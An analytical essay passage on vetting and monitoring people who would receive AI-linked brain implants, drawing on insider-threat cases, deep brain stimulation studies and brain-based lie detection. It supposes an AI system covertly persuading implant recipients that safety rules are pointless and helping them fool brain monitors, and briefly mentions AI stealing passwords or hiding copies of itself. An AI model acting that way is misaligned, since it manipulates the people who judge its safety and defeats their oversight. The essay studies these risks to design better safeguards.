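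The behavioral panel also wanted more screening. According to The Washington Times (2011), its 14 recommendations included requiring people to consent to the release of their medical records before getting a clearance. But Ivins had given that consent in 1980, and such a rule helps only if someone then reads the records.

In 2012 the government compromised by amending the select agent regulations to create a top group called Tier 1, which includes the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola and smallpox viruses. Institutions that hold Tier 1 agents must assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, keep assessing them afterward, and have procedures for staff to report their own and their colleagues' problems. The regulations do not require a polygraph or any particular psychological test. These requirements focus on the most dangerous agents, much as NSABB and the National Research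 Council had suggested when they proposed dividing the list by risk. But the scientist's employer decides who is suitable, and it may badly want to keep the scientist.

### Trusted employees and ignored warnings

Employers in other fields have made similar mistakes. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collect cases from nuclear plants, banks, armies and bodyguard units, and warn managers not to assume that a background check solves the problem. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at a Russian nuclear facility for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Ilyass Boughalab passed a security review at a Belgian nuclear plant in 2009 and left three years later to fight with terrorists in Syria.

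Even someone who stays loyal can be forced to help. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two bank managers, whose vault would open only if both cooperated, and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part in the robbery, but a court acquitted him. Like the nuclear two-person rule, the vault's design relied on one person to stop the other, and the robbers got around it by threatening both. A company with twelve implant recipients would have to consider protecting twelve families, however well it had chosen the recipients.

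Bunn and Sagan also warn managers not to assume that someone will act on obvious warning signs. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, spent years telling colleagues and supervisors that suicide bombing was justified, and he exchanged emails with a known terrorist. In November 2009 he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas. All his formal evaluations had been positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army wanted to keep its psychiatrists, and some colleagues feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like prejudice. Hasan was also about to transfer to another base. Soldiers say that a poor performer who gets good reviews so that another command will take him has been "packaged for export".

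In one study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97 percent of the insiders who sabotaged computer systems had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. This is a good reason to take reports seriously, but saboteurs are so rare that most people who worry a colleague are harmless. A manager could reasonably talk to everyone who is reported, but should not fire them all.

Bunn and Sagan think Ivins was the mailer but doubt that he meant to kill anyone. They think he mainly wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax. The panel put more weight on revenge. The dates count against the view that he didn't mean to kill. The first victim died on October 5, 2001, and the mailer sent the letters to the senators between October 6 and 9, when anyone following the news would have known that anthrax had killed somebody. Still, a person may do something terrible while believing that it serves the public,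 and screeners would not discover that by asking about loyalty.

### The expert whom nobody can replace

The earlier screening examples assumed that a company had 1,000 candidates for a few implants, so if it rejected a trustworthy person by mistake, it could choose somebody else. The National Research Council notes that choosing somebody else is much harder with senior pathogen researchers, because a replacement may not exist.

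A rough calculation shows why some leniency toward experts is reasonable. Removing someone makes sense if the chance that they will do serious harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, is greater than the damage from losing them. Suppose the harm would be 1,000 on some scale. If losing an ordinary technician would do damage of 1, the manager should act when the chance of harm is above 0.1 percent. If losing a leading expert would do damage of 100, the manager should wait until the chance is above 10 percent.

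But an expert can usually also do more harm. If the expert could do 100 times as much harm as the technician, the manager should again act at 0.1 percent. In practice, the manager sees the value of the expert's work every week but may not see the harm until it is too late to prevent it.

None of the accounts quotes a manager saying that Ivins was too valuable to lose, so it is hard to be sure how much this mattered at Fort Detrick. Saathoff emphasizes familiarity more, since colleagues had known Ivins for decades and were comfortable with him. Bunn and Sagan think his long-standing eccentricity had "immunized" the organization against noticing anything worse. The Hasan case is more direct evidence, because the Army's need for psychiatrists was one reason nobody tried to remove him. Together the cases suggest that institutions tend to excuse warning signs in people whose expertise they cannot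 easily replace.

Augmented people would be the hardest to replace. If one of the twelve implant recipients threatened a colleague or hid an accident, suspending that person might halt work that nobody without an implant could follow. A successor would need surgery and perhaps a year of practice. The company would also be used to odd behavior from all twelve.

The company could prepare for this by training more recipients than it needed, although each extra one would raise the chance of having a dangerous person in the group. It could have an outside doctor, whose income did not depend on the project, judge whether a recipient was fit to work. It could also decide in advance that certain acts, such as making a threat or failing to report an accident, would lead to suspension no matter who did them. Without such a rule, a manager who urgently needed a recipient's work would have a strong incentive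 to dismiss a question mark on a form.

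## How implants can change a person who has already been vetted

An implant that stimulates the brain might change the person who receives it. If it affects the recipient's judgment or self-control, the vetting done before the operation will be out of date. Bruce Ivins's case was different because he was disturbed long before the Army screened him, and his clearance did not alter his brain.

The most useful evidence comes from deep brain stimulation (DBS). Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery-powered unit in the chest sends electrical pulses through them. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. The usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure. One part of it helps control movement, and a neighboring part connects to circuits for emotion and reward, so pulses meant for the first part can also affect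 the second.

### A man whose settings changed

*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to a clinic because his hands were shaking more. He was calm and said little. Fifteen minutes after the clinicians adjusted his stimulation, he was agitated and talkative. He jumped up, flailed his arms, and kicked and walked backward when they tested his gait. He could not stop laughing, but he denied feeling euphoric.

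The clinicians turned the stimulation down, which helped for a while, but he kept acting on impulse at home and grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. He said he was "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do". The symptoms went away after another neurologist changed the settings again.

Two weeks later the team repeated the experiment and filmed it. On a questionnaire where a lower score means a better mood, he scored 51 at his usual settings and 43 when they raised the stimulation on the right side. When they switched on one more contact on the left, his score dropped to −4. He paced, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. Back at his usual settings, he scored 46 and was fairly calm.

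This is only one patient, and he may have been unusually susceptible, since a higher dose of his Parkinson's medicine had once caused hallucinations and hypersexuality. But the behavior started and stopped as the settings changed within a single session, so another cause is unlikely.

The clinicians wanted to treat a tremor, and nobody was trying to manipulate him. He had little insight into his own state while he was in the clinic, so he would have sincerely denied any problem to a program that relied on self-reporting. His behavior was obvious to everyone in the room, but an implant setting that made an AI safety researcher slightly less cautious would be much harder to spot.

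### How often stimulation changes behavior

Coutinho and colleagues put the rate of elevated mood after this kind of stimulation at about 4 to 15 percent. Other counts are similar. *Psychotic Symptoms Following Subthalamic DBS in Parkinson's Disease* (Abdollahifard, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 82 patients, nine of whom developed elevated mood during or shortly after a change of settings. Doctors who followed 111 consecutive patients for a year found mania in 18, and nothing they had recorded before surgery predicted which patients would develop it. Other researchers list risk factors, such as being male or having a history of bipolar disorder, so it is unclear how much screening could help.

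Stimulation seems to cure impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling or shopping, in some people and to cause or worsen them in others. A German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, cites a study of 217 patients, 23 of whom had such a disorder before surgery. A year later, 22 of the 23 had recovered, but eight patients had developed a new one. Stiep, Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues, in *Impulse Control Disorders Following Bilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, also found changes in both directions. Nineteen participants, or 11.8 percent, scored more than five points worse a year after surgery.

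In the German guideline's figures, the number of affected patients fell from 23 to 9, which would rightly please a doctor. But a vetting officer would worry that eight of the 194 patients who had no such disorder before the operation (about 4 percent) got worse afterward. A screen for the disorder beforehand would have passed all eight.

The EARLYSTIM trial had the strongest study design. It randomly assigned 251 Parkinson's patients to stimulation plus medicine or to medicine alone. *Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone* (Lhommee, Wojtecki and colleagues, 2018) compared the two groups' behavior after two years. One scale measured the overexcited, impulsive behavior associated with too much dopamine, the brain chemical that Parkinson's drugs replace or imitate. The average score fell by 1.26 points in the stimulation group and rose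 by 1.12 points in the other. However, doctors had also cut the stimulation group's medication by 39 percent, while the other group's rose by 21 percent. The trial therefore shows that stimulation combined with less medication was better for behavior on average, but not how much of the difference came from the electrodes and how much from the smaller doses. Patients and doctors also knew who had an implant, which could have influenced the ratings.

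*In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* reports tests on 20 patients with their stimulation and medication each on and off. The two treatments together made patients more likely to respond too fast, but had no detectable effect on two other aspects of impulsivity, how much evidence they gathered before deciding and how willing they were to wait for a larger reward. Those two matter more for a researcher judging whether an AI system is safe, so the result is mildly reassuring, although a test of 20 people could easily miss a small effect.

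### Disease, drugs and the "bubble"

Philosophers and ethicists have often gone further and written that DBS changes a patient's personality or identity. Frederic Gilbert of the University of Tasmania and two colleagues objected in 2018, in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*. They searched more than 1,500 articles and found that the theoretical debate had grown quickly but rested on very few first-hand studies, many of them reports of single cases. They still considered the possible changes a serious concern and wanted better ways to measure them.

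One difficulty is that a patient with Parkinson's disease might become withdrawn or reckless without any surgery. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a reply to Gilbert's article, emphasizes that the disease damages brain regions involved in motivation, inhibition and judgment. Parkinson's drugs can also cause compulsive behavior, and doctors usually change the doses after the operation. A 2026 review, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, describes a year-long study in which lower doses explained most of the early improvement in impulse control.

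In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked patients and their close relatives whether the patient's personality had changed since treatment began. Of 17 patients with deep brain stimulation (DBS), 12 said they had become less outgoing, and 14 of the 17 relatives reported more anxiety and emotional instability. The researchers also asked 15 patients who had no electrodes, only a pump that delivers medicine to the gut, and 11 of their relatives also reported more emotional instability. The implants may therefore have contributed little to the changes. Everyone also answered from memory, in some cases years later.

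*Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) compared 23 Parkinson's patients who had deep brain stimulation (DBS), 23 who took only medicine and 23 people without Parkinson's. Of five personality traits, the two patient groups differed clearly only in extraversion, which was lower in the DBS group. But the DBS patients had been ill for an average of 17 years, against about 9 for those who took only medicine, and nobody had tested either group before treatment. The study is therefore weak evidence of a change in extraversion, and because the groups were small, it is also weak evidence that the other traits stayed the same.

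Gilbert and his colleagues seem to be right that there is little good evidence that DBS routinely changes who people are. But abrupt changes in the behavior of a minority of patients are enough to cause problems for vetting. There is much better evidence that certain settings can cause these changes, because doctors have watched the behavior disappear when they changed the settings back.

Scharfenort and colleagues also found that eight of the 17 DBS patients thought they had become more agreeable, while their relatives tended to say the opposite. Neither side is necessarily right, but a vetting program that asked only the recipients would have missed the disagreement.

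### From patients to healthy researchers

Suppose, for illustration, that the twelve implant recipients in the earlier scenario had the same risk of an episode of elevated mood as Parkinson's patients. If that risk were 4 percent each, the chance that at least one would have an episode would be about 39 percent. At 15 percent each, it would be about 86 percent.

These figures do not reliably predict the risk from AI-coupled implants, because the patients have a damaged dopamine system and most take drugs that can cause the same symptoms. Their electrodes also sit next to circuits for emotion, because stimulation there treats tremor. A healthy person with an implant elsewhere in the brain might face a much lower risk, and an implant that only reads brain activity would not stimulate anything. The risk could also be higher, since an AI-coupled implant might be meant to affect reasoning, whereas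 any such effect from Parkinson's treatment is unintended.

A more basic difference between medical stimulation and cognitive augmentation is that the pulses from a deep brain stimulation (DBS) device carry no information about the world. They can make a patient giddy, but they can't convey a claim, such as that a particular AI system is safe. The link in the scenario would deliver facts, plans and arguments, and no group of patients has lived with anything like that.

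When an implant treats a psychiatric illness, changing the person may even be the aim. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out that successful stimulation can free patients from intrusive thoughts and let them act more as they wish to. An implant program would have similar difficulty interpreting changes, because it would want its recipients to think differently. It would need to decide beforehand which changes it intended.

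### Rita Leggett's implant

An implant can also change a person without sending signals into the brain. In 2010 the Seattle company NeuroVista began testing a device to warn people with severe epilepsy that a seizure was coming. Surgeons in Melbourne implanted it in 15 people. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software tailored to each patient looked for the patterns that came before a seizure. When it found them, a handheld unit lit up red and beeped.

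*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) describes Rita Leggett, who was 49 when she joined a trial of a brain implant that warned of seizures. Since she was 18, she had been having a seizure about once a week, without warning, and one had thrown her down a flight of stairs and broken her jaw. The implant gave her about 15 minutes' notice, enough time to take medicine that stopped the seizure. She felt like a new person, and told Kenneally that she and the device "became one."

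The device worked this well for only three of the ten people who completed the trial. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six participants. Four said the device gave them more confidence or control, and one of these said she felt she could do anything. A fifth ignored it. The sixth felt she had lost control and became depressed. Hannah Galvin gave Kenneally a similar account. She had thought of her epilepsy as a minor interruption until the warning light kept flashing, because the device was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. She hated the device and was enormously relieved when it was removed.

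Six interviews can't show how common either reaction is, but a red light was enough to transform how two people saw themselves, in opposite directions. Even a read-only implant might therefore change its recipient through what it lets them do or learn about themselves.

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million. According to the Star-Telegram, no company would be there to help if a wire broke or the wound became infected, and the battery was designed to last only three years. The trial team let Leggett keep the implant as long as they could before surgeons removed it. "I would've done anything to keep it," she told researchers. She wept when Kenneally visited her six years later and asked about the device.

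Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, followed one participant, Leggett, over six years and reported lasting trauma after her implant was removed. They suggest that removing it may have infringed her rights. Part of her loss was that she could no longer predict her seizures, which would distress anyone. But she also described leaving a part of herself behind, and it would be a mistake to dismiss that because it is difficult to measure.

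### Taking back an implant and taking back a badge

A commander who suspends a missile officer under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) takes away a task. The officer may be humiliated and may lose a career, but keeps the same memory and ability to think. Leggett, who had done nothing wrong, lost something she regarded as part of herself. An augmented person who had relied on an AI system for every difficult thought might lose more than she did.

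The first obstacle to revoking an implant is medical. Unlike taking back a badge, removing an implant requires another operation, and a surgeon may reasonably refuse to perform one that the patient does not want and that has no medical purpose.

The company might reply that every recipient signed an agreement to give the implant back. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) argues that even if this consent was valid before surgery, it may not authorize removal later. Nobody can know before the operation what living with the device will be like, so a person who comes to depend on it and experience it as part of themselves will have agreed to return it without knowing what removal would mean. Zhao and Lin think the original consent still has some value, but they want researchers to ask again at intervals and to treat leaving a study as a separate decision from giving up the device.

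This is a humane rule for patients like Leggett, who threatened nobody. It fits badly with an implant program that would revoke a device to protect other people. The company would want to hold a recipient to an earlier promise precisely when the recipient may have changed for the worse. If it needed fresh consent, a recipient being steered by an AI system could sincerely refuse. But a company that could enforce the promise whenever it liked would have dangerous power over its researchers, including any who objected to its plans. An independent panel could decide whether the danger was serious enough to enforce the promise, as courts decide whether to commit a person to a psychiatric hospital.

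The law gives little guidance so far. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a 2025 review, finds growing recognition that existing laws may be inadequate for the risks that removal poses to thinking and personality. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* raises the possibility that the right to mental integrity covers a permanent implant, which would make removing it by force closer to injuring someone than to confiscating equipment. This possibility rests on the view, held by some philosophers and rejected by many, that a notebook or a device can be part of a person's mind if it does the work that memory or reasoning would otherwise do. Even so, a company would be unwise to leave the question for a court to settle during an emergency.

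### Switching off the link

A less drastic response would be to disconnect the AI system and leave the hardware in the person's head. This needs no surgery, takes effect at once and can be reversed, so it looks much more like a PRP suspension. The company could also disconnect the AI system partially, for example by letting it receive questions but not send unrequested suggestions.

Turning off an implant does not always undo its effects. *Persistence of mania after cessation of stimulation following subthalamic deep brain stimulation* (2018) reports a case in which mania continued after the stimulation stopped. One of the three patients with psychosis whom Abdollahifard and colleagues describe did not recover after doctors turned the stimulation off, although the disease itself may have been to blame. With an AI link, the lasting effect is more likely to be a changed belief. If an AI system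 had spent a year persuading a researcher that a safety rule was pointless, the researcher would still believe it after the link was turned off.

Disconnection would still harm the recipient. The University of Basel describes research on "neuroabandonment", which is what happens to people whose implants are removed, switched off or left without support. Somebody would also have to maintain the hardware, perhaps for decades. A company could set aside money for this before the first operation, so that recipients would not depend on the company's survival as Leggett depended on NeuroVista's.

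The company could learn early how disconnection affects each person by scheduling a week without the link every few months, starting soon after surgery, when recipients depended on it least. Suspension would then be a familiar event with known effects. The company could also ask recipients to judge the same kind of AI system with the link on and off, as a crude version of the test that Coutinho and colleagues ran on their patient. A recipient who judged the system safe with the link on and dangerous with it off might only be thinking better with help, and one who remembered last week's arguments would not be giving an independent answer. But a large, repeated shift in one direction would be worth investigating.

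### The half of the pair that nobody vetted

Vetting the twelve recipients would reveal nothing about the AI system linked to their implants. Investigators could search a recipient's bank records and interview the recipient's neighbors and still miss a flaw that biased the system toward one kind of answer. The system could also change faster than any human colleague. Developers might replace it several times between two rounds of background checks, so the recipient and system working together in December would not be the pair the company approved in January.

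Experiments with ordinary software have shown this influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favor one side. These users' posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a later survey of their own opinions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, which tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training and prompting affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size or tailoring arguments to the individual did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company therefore could not assume that only good arguments would sway its implant recipients.

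These participants typed or read for a short time, mostly about politics. Experts working on their own subject might be harder to sway, but they would also use the AI system all day for years, which could make the effect larger. Nobody has measured this effect in people using AI through an implant. AI can influence people through a screen too, but an implant makes the problem worse if recipients can't tell which ideas came from it. There is already a faint hint of this. A BCI user quoted in slides by Gilbert said his device sometimes moved without a command, and he recalled wondering, "Did I think that?" An opinion that arrived in the same way would be harder to notice than a movement, which he could see.

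Some partial remedies are straightforward. The company could couple its recipients to an older AI system that other people had studied thoroughly, and prevent it from learning from them. It could reevaluate the recipient and the AI together after every update, since a small change of settings was enough to transform Coutinho's patient. People other than the recipients should also test the system, because recipients might be least able to find a flaw in their own link.

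### Breaking into an implant

An outsider could also try to take control of the device. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because an intruder within radio range could have altered their pacing. The agency knew of no patient who had been harmed. Marin and colleagues found in *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (2018) that the radio link of a commercial nerve stimulator lacked adequate protection against unauthorized commands. Cavuoto, who edits a trade newsletter, quotes an implant user who worries that her device has no security and says she depends on nobody in her life wanting to hack it.

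The lack of any known attack on a patient's implant offers little reassurance about the implants of people who decide whether AI systems are safe. Hardly anyone has a reason to attack a patient's pacemaker, but a foreign government might have a very good reason to attack the implant of someone in that role, and could spend years on it.

Inglese and Lavazza (2021), in *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want*, propose that any device able to interfere with the mind should detect unauthorized access to brain data and unauthorized changes to brain function, warn the user, and be able to stop both. They admit this could be expensive and delay new products. They also consider people who want to merge with machines and don't care about such protection. An adult may ordinarily take that risk, but Inglese and Lavazza note that the choice can affect everyone else. The twelve recipients'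 choices plainly can, so the company should not let them waive the safeguard.

Like any rule against unauthorized changes, the safeguard might catch a stranger who broke into the link, but not a harmful update the company had approved or bad advice from the AI system itself.

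## Using brain signals to check whether someone can be trusted

A brain implant might change its recipient after vetting, but it could also make the recipient easier to monitor. Background checks and polygraphs give investigators information about a person only occasionally, while an implant could send recordings of the person's brain activity to a company all day. How useful those recordings are depends on what anyone can learn from them.

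### Recognition, lies and future conduct

Suppose someone has stolen an AI system's files and hidden the drive inside a piano. The company might want to know whether an implant recipient recognizes the hiding place, is lying about the theft, or will steal something next year. Each question needs a different test, and only recognition tests have a good record.

Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, explain how recognition tests work. An examiner investigating a theft shows the person a series of pictures, such as a desk, a car, a locker and a piano. An innocent person should find them all equally dull, but the piano means something to the thief. A rare and meaningful item produces a rise in voltage toward the back of the head, starting about 300 milliseconds after it appears. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this response,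 called the P300, through electrodes on the scalp. Other brain activity obscures a single response, so the examiner shows each picture many times and averages the results.

The choice of pictures matters a great deal, because a gun shown among kitchen utensils would stand out to anybody. If it is shown among other weapons, it should stand out only to someone who knows the criminal used it or who is especially fond of guns.

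This test works only if the examiner knows something that an innocent person does not. The National Research Council noted that it therefore can't be used for most security screening, where nobody knows whether anything has happened. A company could use it to investigate a known theft, but not to find out whether one had happened.

Lie detection measures signs of arousal and mental conflict, so it doesn't require a secret detail. These reactions often come with holding back a true answer and giving a false one, but honest people can have them too.

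Prediction is harder still, because a person who will betray the company in two years may not have thought of it yet. The closest research concerns lies about plans. In *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* (2026), researchers recorded EEG while people with nothing to gain or lose lied about what they were going to do. Even a perfect version of that test would find only plans people had already made. Most convicted spies apparently had no plan to spy when the government hired them.

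### Accuracy in the laboratory

EEG recognition tests often classify more than 85 percent of participants correctly and occasionally all of them, according to Rissman and Murphy. The "guilty" participants have usually committed a mock crime or learned a secret from the experimenter.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where brain cells are active. *Polygraphy vs fMRI in lie detection* compared fMRI with the polygraph on the same people, who each wrote down a number and concealed it. Experts tried to identify the number from either the brain scans or the polygraph recordings, and those using the scans were 24 percent more likely to succeed. This advantage is real but modest, given that fMRI requires a person to lie still inside a scanner.

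Lie detection looks weaker when examined closely. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, scanned 33 people playing a game for money. The player saw two options. One paid the player $10 and a partner $7, and the other paid the reverse. The player then sent a message to the partner, who would choose an option without seeing the amounts. In one version, the message was a true or false claim about which option would earn the partner more. In the other, the player only stated a preference, which could be selfish but could not be a lie.

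The researchers trained a program to recognize lying from the scans. When given two scans from a new person, one averaged across lies and the other across truths, the program identified which was which 78.8 percent of the time. On individual choices, it scored 56.6 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A company's examiner would be in a situation much closer to the second, because the suspect's answers would not already be sorted into lies and truths.

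The program was also almost as good at identifying selfish choices in the version of the game without lies, and it could not tell a lie from an honest but selfish message. It had apparently learned to detect something like self-interest. Lee and colleagues then retrained it to detect lies while failing to identify selfish choices in the honest game, and the new version could distinguish lying from selfishness. But the retraining removes only the sources of confusion that are also present in the honest game, so an honest recipient who feared that the company would not believe them might still look like a liar.

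Work published in 2026 adds little to the case for using brain signals to check whether someone can be trusted. PsyPost's *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing* describes an EEG experiment in which researchers tried to identify what kind of personal information each of 32 people was lying about. They got 24 right and one wrong, and the other seven were inconclusive. However, the participants lied on instruction, which is quite unlike deciding to deceive an employer. In *Castles in the Sky?*, Rustad and Brennen (2026) reviewed two decades of fMRI research and concluded that the method is not suited to lie detection. Group results are weak evidence of whether one person told a particular lie, and an uncooperative person can easily interfere with the test.

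### Moving a toe

The best-known demonstration of such interference is *Lying in the scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011). Participants hid that they recognized their own date of birth among other dates, and the scans detected this with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers then taught them to make a tiny, invisible movement of a finger or toe when certain other dates appeared, which made those dates meaningful too. Accuracy fell to 33 percent.

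This trick was partly physical, and a scanner might detect the brain preparing the movement. Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues therefore tested a purely mental one in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (2019). Twenty students at the University of Padua each hid a secret digit. After only 12 practice trials, they concentrated on the font and color of the secret digit when it appeared, and recalled memories connected with the other digits when those appeared. With the trick, the test's score on the accuracy index used for polygraphs fell from 0.86 to 0.71. An analysis of the whole brain was less affected, but it was less accurate to begin with.

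Examiners have had some success against countermeasures, and recognition tests may well become hard to beat. One redesigned EEG test stayed above 90 percent accuracy in several studies where participants used countermeasures. It still caught over 80 percent of people trained in a more sophisticated mental trick, Rissman and Murphy report. Another approach flashes images so quickly that mostly the familiar ones reach awareness. *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces* (2026) argues that this approach should resist countermeasures because people can't easily choose not to notice a face they know, though the researchers have so far shown this resistance only with names.

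Lie detection has a different weakness. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* (2018) shone light through the scalp to measure effort in brain areas that hold back a response. The method could identify people who lied infrequently but not people who lied often, perhaps because lying had become easier for them. The study had only 32 participants, but it suggests that a company using this method might miss practiced liars.

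All these results come from recordings made outside the skull. Implanted electrodes record a much cleaner signal, but only from the small area around them. Electrodes placed to decode speech could easily miss activity elsewhere in the brain when the person recognizes an object such as a piano.

### Decoding silent speech

The most impressive decoding from inside the skull has been of words. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes four people who had lost clear speech, three to ALS and one to a stroke. All had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When they silently said words to themselves, the activity there resembled a weaker version of the activity when they tried to speak aloud.

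Three of them then used a system that turned silent sentences into text as they went along.

| Vocabulary | Participants | Words decoded wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 3 | 14 to 33 percent |
| 125,000 words | 2 | 26 to 54 percent |

The participants were cooperating. They trained the system with up to an hour of similar practice and earlier recordings of attempted speech, then silently repeated sentences the researchers had given them.

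Kunz and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could pick up words they had not asked participants to think. When two participants counted colored shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up rising numbers. When the researchers asked people to think freely about something, such as a favorite movie quote, the output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase but no complete, intelligible sentences.

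The team tried two safeguards to keep such a device from speaking a user's private remarks aloud. One keeps the decoder locked until the user silently says a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system detected the keyword with 98.75 percent accuracy. The other trains devices that decode attempted speech to treat silent speech as silence. It worked on recorded data, but the team had not yet tried it live.

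These protections are good against accidents but not against an employer, because a company that received the raw recordings could run a second decoder on them that needs no keyword.

### Why silent words are not intentions

Much of what people think never becomes words. When one participant in the study by Kunz and colleagues memorized sequences of arrows, the decoder could identify them, probably because she was silently saying "up" or "right". When she memorized a shape drawn in lines, the electrodes picked up nothing about it. They might also miss a recipient picturing the route to the server room.

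Other decoders do not depend on silent speech. Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, describes "mind captioning", which generates a written description of a scene that the person never put into words. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, note that brain areas dealing with meaning are active whether or not someone intends to communicate. They therefore consider decoding from these areas a greater threat to privacy than decoding from areas that control speech. A company that wanted to monitor its implant recipients would be most interested in the areas dealing with meaning.

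Even a perfect transcript of somebody's thoughts would be hard to interpret. If it contained the sentence "I could copy the files tonight," the recipient might be planning a theft, noticing a security flaw, remembering a film or feeling horrified by a passing idea. A monitor could also mistake a colleague's remark for the recipient's own thought. Kunz and colleagues found that listening and silent reading produced activity similar to silent speech, and for one participant they could identify words she heard more accurately than words she tried to say.

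The decoder also adds some of the content itself, because it infers what is most probable from patterns it has learned. Ienca compares this to making out unfamiliar handwriting. A language model that fills gaps with likely words could turn an unclear signal into a fluent confession.

A person may drop an intention an hour after forming it, and values show up in choices over years, often contradicting what the person believes about themselves. Decoding more words per minute from brain signals does not solve either problem. It also would not expose an implant recipient whom an AI system was steering, because the recipient's private thoughts would be sincere.

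### The case for monitoring

Monitoring looks most promising for detecting impairment. Employers already use cruder devices for this. *Provide a résumé, cover letter and access to your brain?* (Farahany, 2023) mentions the SmartCap, which tracks workers' fatigue, and earbuds whose maker promises to measure stress and attention. Welcome to the Jungle's *How neurotech could boost your performance at work* reports that transport and manufacturing companies welcomed a SmartCap headband that detects microsleeps. It also quotes Farahany, who criticizes much workplace monitoring, as saying that most people judge their own fatigue poorly.

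An implant could do this better because it would compare each recipient's brain signals with their own past recordings. Ienca notes that a speech implant might show cognitive decline or a response to medication without decoding a single sentence. A recording might have revealed the change in the Parkinson's patient who became giddy when clinicians adjusted his settings, even though he had little insight into it. Monitoring would also still work after colleagues had grown used to someone's odd behavior, as Bruce Ivins's colleagues had.

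Detecting a microsleep is much easier than detecting bad judgment, though. The seizure-warning implant described earlier worked really well for only a minority of its users, even though seizures cause dramatic changes in the brain's electrical activity. Nobody knows whether recklessness about AI safety shows up in brain recordings, or what it would look like if it did.

Deterrence is a better argument for monitoring than accuracy. Robert Hanssen said a high risk of detection would have stopped him, and a recipient could decide not to steal anything if they believed the company might notice a guilty reaction. The National Research Council thought even a lenient test could deter people, as long as they didn't know how lenient it was. The twelve implant recipients are very clever, though, and might soon work this out and no longer be deterred.

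Fairness is also an argument for monitoring brain signals. Missile officers give their commanders access to their medical records in return for a dangerous job, and a volunteer who wants far greater power could reasonably accept closer scrutiny. This argument supports monitoring fatigue more than monitoring private thoughts, which no commander has ever been able to inspect.

### The case against it

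The volunteer's consent would become less free over time, because a researcher who objected to a new kind of monitoring could lose both a job and an implant they had come to think with. Government Technology's *Tech's Next Goal* warns that brain monitoring becomes "insidious" once it is mandatory and employers use it to decide whom to hire, promote or fire. OnLabor's *Neuro surveillance and the right to be humans at work* calls for urgent restrictions on most such practices, because managers already have so much power over workers.

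Monitoring could also damage the work itself. People who check AI systems for safety have to imagine how a system might deceive its makers or escape their control, for example by stealing passwords or hiding copies of itself. A monitor that flagged malicious ideas would flag the best researchers most often, and they might learn to avoid thinking about the threats they were hired to study.

Constant monitoring would also multiply false alarms. If a monitor checked each of the twelve recipients once an hour during the working day, it would make about 24,000 checks a year. At an error rate of 1 percent, about 240 of those would be false alarms, or roughly one every working day. Real threats are rare, which makes the problem worse, as it does for the polygraph. Managers would soon stop investigating the alarms.

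Someone would also have to store the recordings. *Promises but Also Perils* (2026) argues that once people can decode brain activity, they may use that ability for purposes far from the one that justified the research. A chief executive could search the recordings for signs of disloyalty, and a foreign government could steal them for blackmail. The company would probably need an AI system to interpret so much data. If that system was related to the one linked to the implants, the company would be relying on a possible source of the problem to detect it.

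The recipients would also be unusually good at defeating such checks, because anyone who uses a brain implant learns to produce the signals that the device responds to. With years of practice and immediate feedback, a recipient might learn to produce reassuring signals too, perhaps with help from the AI system. The Padua students managed something similar after 12 practice trials.

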